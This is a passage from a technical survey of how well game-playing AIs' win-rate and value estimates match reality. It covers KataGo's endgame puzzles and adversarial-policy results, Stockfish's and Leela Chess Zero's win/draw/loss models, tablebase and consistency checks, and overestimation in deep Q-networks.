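The win rate KataGo displays is an average over the positions its search has evaluated. A user of the Online Go Server explains in *Analyze mode win percentage doesn't start at 50% for even games?* that this figure estimates the chance of winning if KataGo played both sides from the current position, not the user's own chance. As in chess, weaker players win less often from a given lead. Rendu (2023), in *Go players should not trust AI win rate*, analysed a large database of online and professional games and found that the human win rate is significantly lower than the AI's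 figure, even for 9-dan professionals, the highest rank. Rendu's formula for the human win rate also uses the players' strength and the move number.

None of this makes KataGo miscalibrated, since its estimates are for games against itself, so the fair test is self-play. In a 2018 forum thread, *On the accuracy of winrates*, a user called Vance proposed finding 1,000 positions that a program rates at 60% for Black, playing them all out, and counting Black's wins. The standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points. Another user, moha, replied that one could tabulate old self-play games instead, but thought that Leela Zero, the open-source program under discussion, didn't store its win rates. KataGo's training data do include the search's value at each turn, because it is a training target for the error output.

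So the materials for a reliability diagram exist, but nobody appears to have published one for KataGo, either on self-play or on rated games. moha guessed that win rates are reasonably accurate near 50% and 100% and somewhat off in between, but the evidence below concerns special kinds of position.

### Endgame puzzles with known answers

Near the end of a Go game, the undecided areas can be separate enough for a program to solve each one exactly and combine the answers. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a program to check KataGo's moves. They began with 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each puzzle, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. They also used modified versions, with safe stones marking off the undecided areas.

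To get more positions, Husna and Müller had the solver play nine of the modified puzzles to the end and saved the position after each move. This produced a set of 126 positions called "perfect games". Another 371 positions came from simplified versions of one puzzle, C.11. Husna and Müller tested a strong and a weak KataGo network, each by itself and with a search of 100 visits (simulations) per move. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose a winning move, averaged over five runs.

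| Positions | Weak network | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles (22) | 40% | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| Modified puzzles (22) | 36% | 41% | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect games (126) | 78% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| Simplified C.11 (371) | 96% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The two larger sets are much easier, largely because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the original puzzles have only one or two. In full matches against the solver, the strong network with 500 visits won from 90.8% of the perfect-games positions and from all the simplified ones. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then started to fall.

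The win rates behind the mistakes were too low for a winning move in one puzzle and too high for losing moves in another. In puzzle C.3, White's only winning move is at K1, but KataGo's win rate for every move stayed below 40%. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further search went to a losing move. In the modified C.11, both winning and losing moves had high win rates. KataGo settled on a winning move at about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one when it searched deeper. Husna and Müller note that in theory the win rate should approach 1 for every winning move and 0 for every losing one, and they leave measuring the errors to future work.

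Such a measurement would show how far KataGo's values are from those under perfect play, not whether they are calibrated. If KataGo never plays K1 as White, White may well lose most self-play games from C.3, and a win rate below 40% could be a fair forecast of those games. Testing this would require rollouts from the same positions.

### A 99% chance of winning, one move from defeat

Wang, Gleave and colleagues exposed KataGo's most serious errors by training a program, which they call the adversary, solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

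The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left some of its stones inside territory that KataGo seemed to control. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, that territory doesn't count until KataGo captures the stones. KataGo passed anyway, the adversary passed in reply, and KataGo lost on points. In a sample of 250 games against KataGo without search, this happened 247 times.

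Those games provide the closest thing to a calibration test of KataGo's value head. After KataGo's last move, its estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% in all 250 games, but it won only three of them, or 1.2%. Each forecast comes from a different game, so the results are independent. KataGo's network also forecast a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.3. The adversary, which had the same kind of value head, estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6% on average and won 98.8% of the games. So a network of this type can evaluate these positions accurately if its training includes them.

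Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. This stopped the first adversary completely, and they trained another. The new adversary leaves a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which decides the game. A person who has played for only a few months might see the danger. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs.

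This cyclic adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% of 50 games at one million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game it lost. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring, usually several moves after KataGo could last have saved it. AlphaGo's estimate was similarly slow to fall in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, but that was a single game. Wang and colleagues averaged the cross-entropy of KataGo's forecasts over many lost games and found that it stayed well above its usual level in self-play until about 40 or 50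 moves from the end.

In some games the estimate swung back and forth before its final drop. In one game reported on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate was 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, under 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268, and under 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. By the reasoning applied to OpenAI Five's third game, a calibrated estimate of 1% should later reach 99% in at most one game in 99, and an estimate of 99% should fall to 1% just as rarely. KataGo's estimate made four such jumps in 22 moves, so even someone who doesn't know how the game ended can tell that it was unreliable. But this warning comes late, after the estimate has been high and steady for a long time.

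### What more search corrects

More search improves KataGo's judgment of these positions but doesn't always correct it. For each of ten games KataGo lost, Wang's co-author Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, identified the last position from which it could still have won. KataGo had used 1,600 visits in those games and had chosen a losing move in all ten positions. With 50,000 visits it preferred a winning move in five of them, and with 500,000 in eight.

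Those games were against an early version of the adversary, which had trained against at most 256 visits. The final version had trained against up to 131,072 visits, and it set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for the early version. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move in all five.

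Researchers compared KataGo's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, in two positions that differed by one stone, which determined whether the ring was complete. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate sets of activations within a layer) differed strongly. A later KataGo network, which had trained on cyclic positions, differed from the original mainly in similar channels. This suggests where in the network the misjudgment arises, but it doesn't explain what the network computes there or why the result is wrong.

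### How an average hides a rare error

Wu has suggested that programs like KataGo struggle to judge whether ring-shaped groups are safe, and that such groups are normally very rare. Their rarity would explain why millions of training games could leave such a large error uncorrected, and why an ordinary calibration test would miss it.

Nobody has published how often cyclic positions arise in self-play, so suppose that one position in 10,000 belongs to a class that KataGo rates at 99% when the true chance is 1%. Suppose also that it rates a fifth of all positions at 99%, and that apart from this class those ratings are exactly right. The bad class then makes up one in 2,000 of the positions rated 99%, and the observed frequency in that group is

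(1,999 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01) / 2,000 = 0.9895

On a reliability diagram, the point for positions rated 99% would be 0.05 percentage points below the diagonal. A tester would need about 165,000 independent games to distinguish that gap from chance at two standard errors. The error adds less than 0.0001 to the Brier score over all positions. Even if detected, the gap would look like very slight overconfidence across all positions rated 99%.

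Training has the same difficulty. The average cross-entropy in the bad class is about 4.5 higher than it needs to be, a very large excess, but correcting it would lower the average loss over all positions by only 0.00045. The network is therefore under little pressure to learn about rings.

The positions KataGo misreads are rare in self-play, but the adversary makes them common. If it can steer nearly every game into one, then in nearly every game KataGo will at some point estimate a 99% chance of winning when its actual chance is 1%. Good calibration in self-play therefore gives no protection against distribution shift that an opponent causes deliberately.

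Rarity may not be the whole explanation, because KataGo might also miss the capture when it plays the attacker's side, as AlphaGo may have done in training. Its high values would then be correct for self-play. If rarity is the problem, more self-play from cyclic positions should help, but if KataGo misses the capture on both sides, the results of those extra games will often be misleading.

### Defences and later versions

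Wu tried the first remedy in December 2022, when he set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from cyclic positions. Within months the original adversary had almost stopped winning. At 32 visits per move, a defended network from May 2023 won all 50 of its games against it. The labels for the new positions still came from KataGo playing itself, so the improvement suggests that KataGo can learn to evaluate these positions through self-play, and that their rarity in training was at least a large part of the problem.

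However, the repair didn't extend far beyond the positions that Wu had added. When Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the defended networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three kinds of defence. The first was Wu's, with more positions added over time. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat the current network and training the network to beat that adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had proposed that convolutional networks might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones.

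| Defended network | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
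| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, by the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the network nearly always beat the adversaries it had already faced, and the new adversary was almost harmless when the network searched more. But every defended network lost to some new version of the ring, even though the versions look much alike to people and are equally easy for them to avoid. The "gift" attack exploited a separate weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position.

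The transformer's losses are evidence against Wu's proposal that convolution is the cause. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, since training only against opponents that play the same way gives a program little incentive to explore other kinds of positions.

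KataGo also misjudges some positions when no adversary is trying to exploit it. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, its developers trained a network for the small 9×9 board in 2023, partly on large sets of positions that the main networks had significantly misevaluated. They used it to build opening books, which list the best moves and their values. In February 2026 the KataGo project enlarged these books by about 70%. The deeper analysis resolved various blind spots and changed the value of some lines, several moves into the game, from a draw to a win or a loss, or the reverse.

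In August 2026, KataGo's main networks changed to a transformer design. The analysis service AI Sensei reported in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks played significantly stronger at about the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". AI Sensei gave no results for cyclic groups, which the transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues two years earlier was vulnerable to.

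## Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero: probabilities of win, draw and loss

Go games are almost never drawn, but chess games between strong programs usually are when they start from a balanced position. A chess program's forecast therefore needs probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. The open-source program Stockfish computes a single score for the position and converts it to these probabilities with a curve that its developers fit to millions of its own games. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), also open source, has a neural network that outputs the probabilities directly through a win/draw/loss (WDL) head.

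### From a score to three probabilities

Stockfish searches many lines of play and uses a small neural network to evaluate the positions they lead to. The result is a raw score x, which is positive when the player to move is better off. Two formulas turn it into probabilities:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − x)/b))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + exp((a + x)/b))

The rest is the probability of a draw. The parameter a is the raw score at which Stockfish wins half its games, and b sets how quickly the chance of winning rises around that score. The second formula applies the first to the opponent, whose score is −x.

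In the September 2026 fit, a is 304 and b is 61 for a typical middlegame position. At a score of 0, the exponent is 304/61 ≈ 4.98, and exp(4.98) is about 146. Each player's chance of winning is therefore about 1/147, or 0.7%.

| Displayed score | Raw score | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 0.7% | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| +0.50 | 152 | 7.6% | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| +1.00 | 304 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
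| +1.50 | 456 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% |

The displayed score is the raw score divided by a. Chess programs traditionally measured an advantage in pawns, but since Stockfish 15.1, a displayed score of +1 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, according to the release announcement. Nearly all the other games are draws, so the expected score at +1 is about 0.75.

Both parameters depend on how much material is left. Stockfish counts 1 for each pawn, 3 for each knight or bishop, 5 for each rook and 9 for each queen, which gives 78 at the start of the game. The values 304 and 61 apply at a count of 58. With r as the count divided by 58, the September fit is

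a = −142.7r³ + 372.4r² − 340.7r + 415.2

b = 5.9r³ + 15.6r² − 30.6r + 69.6

A raw score of 304 thus gives a 57% chance of winning with every piece on the board, 50% at a material count of 58, and 35% at a count of 17. The first version of the model, from 2020, used the move number instead of material for a similar reason. *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), from Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, reproduces the programmers' explanation that a score of +1 is more likely to lead to a win early in the middlegame than late in the endgame.

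To fit the curve, a script counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and score occurs in a large collection of games. An example entry in *WDL model*, Stockfish's guide to these scripts, shows 668,132 occurrences of a score of 35 at move 1 in drawn games. A second script then finds the coefficients for a and b. Since January 2024 it has chosen the coefficients that maximise the probability of the observed results, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy.

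This procedure is a form of recalibration, so the probabilities should be close to calibrated for games like those in the collection. According to the 2020 note, the curve matched the data "rather closely", especially for win rates between 5% and 95%. But two positions with the same score and material always get the same three probabilities, even if one is a dead draw and the other is risky for both sides. In the championship game discussed above, Stockfish gave a score of 0.0 from move 22 on, while Lc0 gave both players real winning chances. The 2026 curve would have put the chance of a draw near 99% for all of those moves.

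### How the scale drifts

A new network can make Stockfish's scores larger or smaller without changing which moves it prefers. Before November 2022, Stockfish divided its raw scores by a fixed pawn value, so the meaning of the displayed score drifted. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), a 50% chance of winning corresponded to a displayed score of +1.13 in June 2020 and +1.67 in July 2022. Under the convention adopted in November 2022, the meaning of +1.00 stays fixed only as long as the developers keep *a* up to date.

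The notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024), *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025) and *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) record some of the later refits.

| Date | Raw score for a 50% chance of winning |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | 237 |
| June 2021 | 240 |
| April 2022 | 279 |
| July 2022 | 348 |
| January 2024 | 345 |
| March 2025 | 377 |
| January 2026 | 385 |
| September 2026 | 304 |

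The fits up to January 2024 depended on the move number and the later ones on material, so small differences in the table mean little. The last change is much too large to be explained by this difference in method. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reports that the developers fitted the curve to 109 million positions from 2.05 million games, and that *a* fell from 385 to 304. By then, a displayed score of about +0.78 meant what +1.00 was supposed to mean.

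The size of the error in the probabilities follows from the formula. Before the refit, Stockfish displayed +1.00 for a raw score of 385 and gave a 50% chance of winning. With the new parameters, the chance at that score is

1 / (1 + exp((304 − 385)/61)) ≈ 0.79

So the old curve was 29 percentage points too low at that score, a gap that would have been easy to see on a reliability diagram.

The note doesn't explain the drop, but a new network is the likely cause. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) shows that the developers added one on August 19, and the earliest Stockfish version in the new data dates from 28 minutes later. The shape of the curve changed far less than its scale. The ratio b/a was 0.188 in March 2025 and 0.199 in September 2026, and the draw rate at a score of zero was about 99% both times. Stockfish therefore assigned smaller numbers to positions with much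 the same winning chances.

Refitting the curve affects only the displayed scores and probabilities, so the error would not have shown up in Stockfish's playing strength or tournament results. The same is true of mistakes in the conversion code, such as one the developers fixed in January 2024 that had shifted the move number in the model by eight.

### The games behind the curve

The games come from Fishtest, where volunteers' computers play Stockfish against slightly modified versions of itself. *Tweak and update the WDL model*, another note on Next Chess Move, describes how the developers narrowed the selection. They kept only games in which each side had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move and ran on a single processor thread. They also required the two versions to be within about 5 normalised Elo points of each other. They raised the minimum material count from 10 to 17 because including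 barer endgames made the curve less accurate when more pieces were on the board. An endgame with one rook and three pawns on each side has a count of 16 and is therefore excluded from the fit.

The openings also come from a special collection, UHO ("unbalanced human openings"), which gives one side an advantage. If games started from even positions, nearly all would be drawn and it would be hard to tell which version was better. In the September data, 50% of the positions came from drawn games, 24% from wins and 25% from losses.

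The fit uses over two million independent games, so chance has little effect on the curve. The larger uncertainty is whether the curve applies to other games. A score of +0.50 may be easier to convert into a win after one of these unbalanced openings than after a quiet one, and the fit would average over any such difference. More time per move could also change the results. A displayed 50% is therefore a frequency from fast games between Stockfish and a near-copy of itself, starting from unbalanced openings.

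Alternatively, the probabilities could be defined by playing many games from the position itself and counting the results. A deterministic program would play the same game every time. Michel points out in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, that the tester has to introduce some variety into the games, and that the way of doing so may affect the result.

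### Lc0's WDL head and its training games

Lc0 learned from self-play, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, and at first it also had a scalar value head. The developers added software support for a win/draw/loss (WDL) head in February 2019, and networks have included one since July of that year. The WDL head lets Lc0 distinguish a balanced position that either side could still win from one that is almost certainly a draw. An expected score can't do this because it is about the same for both. Probabilities also have an advantage over the traditional score in pawns, whose meaning, as LCZero points out, isn't constant. A lead that grows from one pawn to two usually decides the game, while one that grows from ten to eleven changes nothing.

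The accuracy of the head's probabilities depends on the game results used to train it, and those games include deliberate mistakes. To explore a wider range of positions, Lc0 sometimes plays a random move instead of the one its search prefers, and a setting called the temperature controls how often this happens. Suppose Lc0 would normally win 80% of games from some position, but a later random blunder costs it a tenth of those wins. The win rate in the training data is then 72%, and the network learns to output 0.72. That estimate is calibrated for the training games but too low for a match, where Lc0 doesn't play these random moves.

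Lc0's developers describe two corrections. They adjusted how the temperature changes over a game, and they added a "deblunder" step, which corrects the training results for the effect of deliberate blunders. AlphaGo's developers had avoided the problem by saving only the position after the random move, but this meant discarding the rest of the game.

Even with these corrections, the probabilities reflect the conditions of the training games, in which Lc0 runs only 800 simulations per move. In 2023, its strong networks gave the starting position a draw probability of about 58%. That could be about right for the training games, but it is much too low for a match between strong modern engines, where White has very little chance of winning from the starting position, as Lc0's developers note.

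### Adjusting the probabilities to the players

Version 0.30 of Lc0, released in 2023, lets users rescale the probabilities for particular players. Stockfish's formulas help to show what this involves, because one can also run them backwards. Let w = ln(1/P(win) − 1) and l = ln(1/P(loss) − 1). Then

x/a = (l − w)/(l + w) and b/a = 2/(l + w)

The first ratio is the score on Stockfish's scale, where +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning. The second is the spread, which is large when the result is hard to predict and draws are uncommon. Lc0 added a score type in which +1.00 means the same thing, so that users can compare the two engines' scores directly.

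The WDL output of 395, 324 and 281 per thousand from the first section gives a w of 0.43 and an l of 0.94, so the score is +0.38 and the spread is 1.46. Stockfish's 2026 spread is 0.20. Keeping the score at +0.38 but reducing the spread to 0.20 changes the chances to about 4% for a win, 96% for a draw and 0.1% for a loss. The player is equally far ahead in both forecasts but much less likely to turn that lead into a win in the second.

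Lc0's rescaling narrows the distribution for strong players, who make fewer mistakes, and widens it for weak ones. A second setting, called contempt, shifts the probabilities in favour of the higher-rated player. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes a typical use, in which a player with White sets the opponent's rating 400 points lower and uses Lc0 to find openings that maximise the chances of winning.

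The adjustment doesn't weaken Lc0's search, which still finds combinations that players of the given rating would miss, so a position can look safer or more promising than it is for them. The 2023 announcement also includes no comparison between the rescaled probabilities and the results of real games.

The chess website Lichess takes a more direct approach, by fitting a curve to human games. Lichess converts a Stockfish score in centipawns (hundredths of a point on Stockfish's display) into a "Win%":

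Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A score of zero gives 50%, so the figure is an expected score with draws counted as half. The benchmark is games between players rated 2300 on the site, and Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* specifies that these are rapid games. At +1.00 the formula gives 59%, compared with 75% for Stockfish against itself. The human players need a lead of almost +3.00 to reach 75%.

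A curve fitted to human games can also go out of date when the engine changes. The developer snowballsh improved the Lichess model and fitted it in 2022, the same year Stockfish redefined the scores it displays. If the fit used the older scores, the same coefficient now applies to scores on a different scale. The change of August 2026 would have affected even a curve fitted later, until Stockfish's developers corrected the display.

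### Endgames with known results

Endgame tablebases give chess a source of truth that Go mostly lacks, listing the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Lc0's moves in all the three- and four-piece endgames in which both sides have chances or one side can win with a single extra piece. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

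They compared a weak network from early in training with a strong one. The table shows the number of mistakes in four of the endgames. Its results at 1,600 simulations come from *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), the thesis behind the paper.

| Endgame | Positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
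| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |

These figures measure the choice of moves, so they don't show whether the value estimates were accurate. They do, however, make tablebases more useful for testing calibration. In most positions the result of perfect play can differ from the result of self-play, as in KataGo's endgame puzzles. But Lc0 with search plays these simple endgames almost perfectly, so the two results should almost always agree, and a calibrated value head should give values close to the tablebase's. Haque and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

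They did report the values in a few positions where Lc0 went wrong, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In one, White has a pawn one step from promotion, and Black's rook gives check. Two king moves win, and a third only draws. The network gave the drawing move a value of 0.91, equivalent to an expected score of 96%, and one of the winning moves 0.39. Lc0's search favoured the drawing move for about 6,000 simulations and settled on a winning one only after about 12,000.

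In another position, the network valued the winning move at 0.11 and a drawing move at 0.15. After about 2,200 simulations, the search reached positions that the network valued above 0.99, and the average for the winning move rose sharply. The network's values were accurate close to the win but much too low a few moves earlier. Haque and colleagues chose these positions because Lc0 had made mistakes in them, so they can't show how common such errors are.

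The mistakes were more frequent in rarer kinds of position. Only 3.4% of the tested queen-against-rook positions were draws, and the strong network without search chose a losing move in 2% of those draws, while it made mistakes in 0.15% of the won positions. Rarity may also explain KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups, but Haque and colleagues didn't count how often each kind of endgame came up in Lc0's training.

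Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two programs' networks without search on endgames with three to five pieces. Lc0 made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. Lc0's advantage may be larger in drawn positions because its network learned draws as a separate result, but the networks differ in many other ways. Sadmine and colleagues also set Stockfish's rating to 2850, well below its full strength, which may have added to its mistakes.

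### Consistency checks where nobody knows the truth

No tablebase covers middlegame positions, but some pairs of positions must have the same value, whatever it is. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for such pairs that an engine valued differently. If two evaluations of the same true value differ by d, their average error is at least d/2, regardless of which is wrong.

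Fluri and colleagues ran four checks:

- **Forced move:** when a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it.
- **Recommended move:** the value should stay almost the same after the engine's own preferred move.
- **Swapped colours:** the value should not change when White and Black exchange positions.
- **Rotated board:** without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should make no difference.

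The first three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, and the last used 200,000 artificial positions. Lc0 searched 400 positions for each evaluation. The table shows how often the two values differed by more than a given amount on the scale from −1 to 1, where a difference of 0.5 is 25 percentage points of expected score. The last column is for Stockfish 15.1, which searched enough to match Lc0's playing strength.

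| Check | Lc0, above 0.1 | Lc0, above 0.25 | Lc0, above 0.5 | Stockfish, above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 3.6% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 5.1% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| Swapped colours | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 4.7% |

Large inconsistencies were rare in Lc0, but some were extreme. In a position from a master game, Lc0 estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

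More search reduced the inconsistencies, though slowly. On the recommended-move check, 11.2% of Lc0's values changed by more than 0.25 when it evaluated a single position without searching further, 0.2% with 400 positions, and 0.03% with 3,200. Fluri and colleagues found large differences more often when they searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the rotated boards with the worst results. With 1,600 positions per evaluation, 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards the algorithm examined had differences above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random boards.

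An inconsistency proves that at least one estimate is wrong, but it doesn't prove miscalibration, because errors can average out among positions with the same estimate. If we read the values as forecasts of self-play, though, different values for the original and rotated boards could both be correct, because Lc0 might play worse on the rotated board and get different results. The forced-move check doesn't have this problem, since the same game follows in both cases, so it provides the clearest evidence of error in the forecasts.

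Fluri and colleagues take Stockfish's larger differences as evidence that its conversion from scores to probabilities "is not calibrated". They also note that Stockfish assigns a 100% chance of winning more readily than Lc0, which inflates the differences. The conversion curve is also so steep that, with the 2026 parameters, an increase in score from +0.90 to +1.10 raises the chance of winning from 38% to 62%. Small errors in the score can therefore cause large swings in probability even if the curve is perfectly calibrated. Testing the conversion would require comparing its probabilities with game results.

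### Fortresses and shared training data

A fortress is a position in which the weaker side can hold a draw despite a large disadvantage, because the stronger side has no way to break through. If Stockfish scores a fortress at +3.00, its curve with the 2026 parameters gives a chance of winning above 99.99%, although the game will be drawn. Fortresses are too rare to affect the fit much, and refitting the curve can't separate them from won positions with the same score, so the score itself would have to improve.

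According to its announcement, Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". The announcement attributes this to refinements to the search, including one that adjusts evaluations according to patterns found while searching, but gives no figures for fortresses. Stockfish 19 introduced a new network design and dropped a second, smaller network that had performed poorly in some positions.

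The two engines' estimates are also no longer independent. According to Stockfish's announcement of version 19, the developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all evaluated by a strong Lc0 network. Stockfish still does its own search and fits its own curve to results, so it can correct some of Lc0's errors. But if Lc0 misjudges a certain kind of fortress, Stockfish's network was trained on the same misjudgment, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if they had been trained separately.

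## Deep Q-networks and actor-critic agents: values that run too high

AlphaGo, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero learn their values mainly from the results of finished games. Agents for video games and robot control usually rely much more on bootstrapping, and they choose the action with the highest estimated value. This combination pushes the estimates up, so the agents tend to predict more reward than they collect.

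### The largest of several noisy estimates

These agents estimate the value of actions as well as states. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In the game on the five-square strip, doubling from the middle has a Q-value of 0.6, while playing an ordinary round from there has a Q-value of 0.69 if White never doubles later.

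Q-learning, the basic method for learning Q-values, bootstraps from the best-looking action in the next state. Its training target is

R + γ max Q(next state, a)

where the maximum runs over all available actions a. Suppose the next state offers four equally good actions with true value V, and each estimate equals V plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation s. Every estimate is right on average, but the largest of them is below V only when all four errors are negative, which happens one time in 16. The probability that the largest error is below xs is Φ(x)⁴, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Writing φ for the normal density, the average of the largest error is

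s ∫ x · 4φ(x)Φ(x)³ dx ≈ 1.03 s

The excess grows with the number of actions, from 0.56 s for two to 1.82 s for 18, the full set of joystick moves on the Atari 2600 games console. The excess is largest when the actions are equally good. If one action is far better than the rest, it nearly always has the highest estimate, and its error averages about zero.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on the overestimation for m equally good actions whose errors sum to zero. If the mean squared error is C, the largest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With four actions, this is 0.58 times the root-mean-square error. The bound doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

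Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. Suppose every state has four equally good actions and training leaves errors of size s around the average target. With a discount of 0.99, the excess is 1.02 s one step back and about 9.7 s ten steps back. It stops growing at the value B that satisfies

B = γ(B + 1.03 s), so B = 1.03 s × γ/(1 − γ) ≈ 102 s

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and the true value is 100, an upward error of 1 (1%) in each estimate could roughly double the predicted value, because the errors accumulate across steps. The effect is smaller in most real tasks because many states have a clear best action and the errors for different actions are often similar.

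One remedy is to choose the action with one set of estimates and take its value from another. If the two sets have independent errors, the second is not systematically too high for the chosen action, and the excess in the four-action example disappears. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, an excess of ρ × 1.03 s remains.

### Atari: predictions against returns

The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind developed to play Atari games, takes the last four frames of the screen and outputs a Q-value for each action. Its targets come from a target network, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for 10,000 steps at a time. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Double DQN, in which the current network picks the next action and the target network estimates that action's value. The two networks are far from independent, and they are identical right after each copy, so Double DQN briefly becomes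 ordinary Q-learning.

DQN's training clips rewards to between −1 and 1 and discounts them by 0.99 per step. Its Q-values therefore predict the discounted sum of clipped rewards rather than the game score, and any value above 100 must be wrong. To test the predictions, van Hasselt and colleagues took the network's highest Q-value at each step and averaged it over 125,000 steps of play, at regular points in training. They then ran the best policy from each training run and averaged the discounted return from every state it visited.

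DQN's predictions ended up above the returns in all 49 games tested, sometimes vastly so. The overestimation was most extreme in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. The returns came from the best policy of each run rather than the last, so the comparison probably understates the final error in these two games.

Double DQN's predictions were much closer to its returns than DQN's were, and it usually played better. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. But overestimation isn't always harmful. DQN played Pong optimally even though its values were slightly too high, since adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change which action has the highest value.

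These tests compare averages over all visited states. They show whether an agent's value estimates are too high overall, but not whether states with a predicted return of 20 yield 20 on average, as calibration requires.

Ten years later, *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that both DQN and Double DQN had scored zero in the 2015 tests. The paper's method trains two Q-functions that share most of a network but have separate output layers, and each takes its targets from the other. The method reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and improved play in 47.

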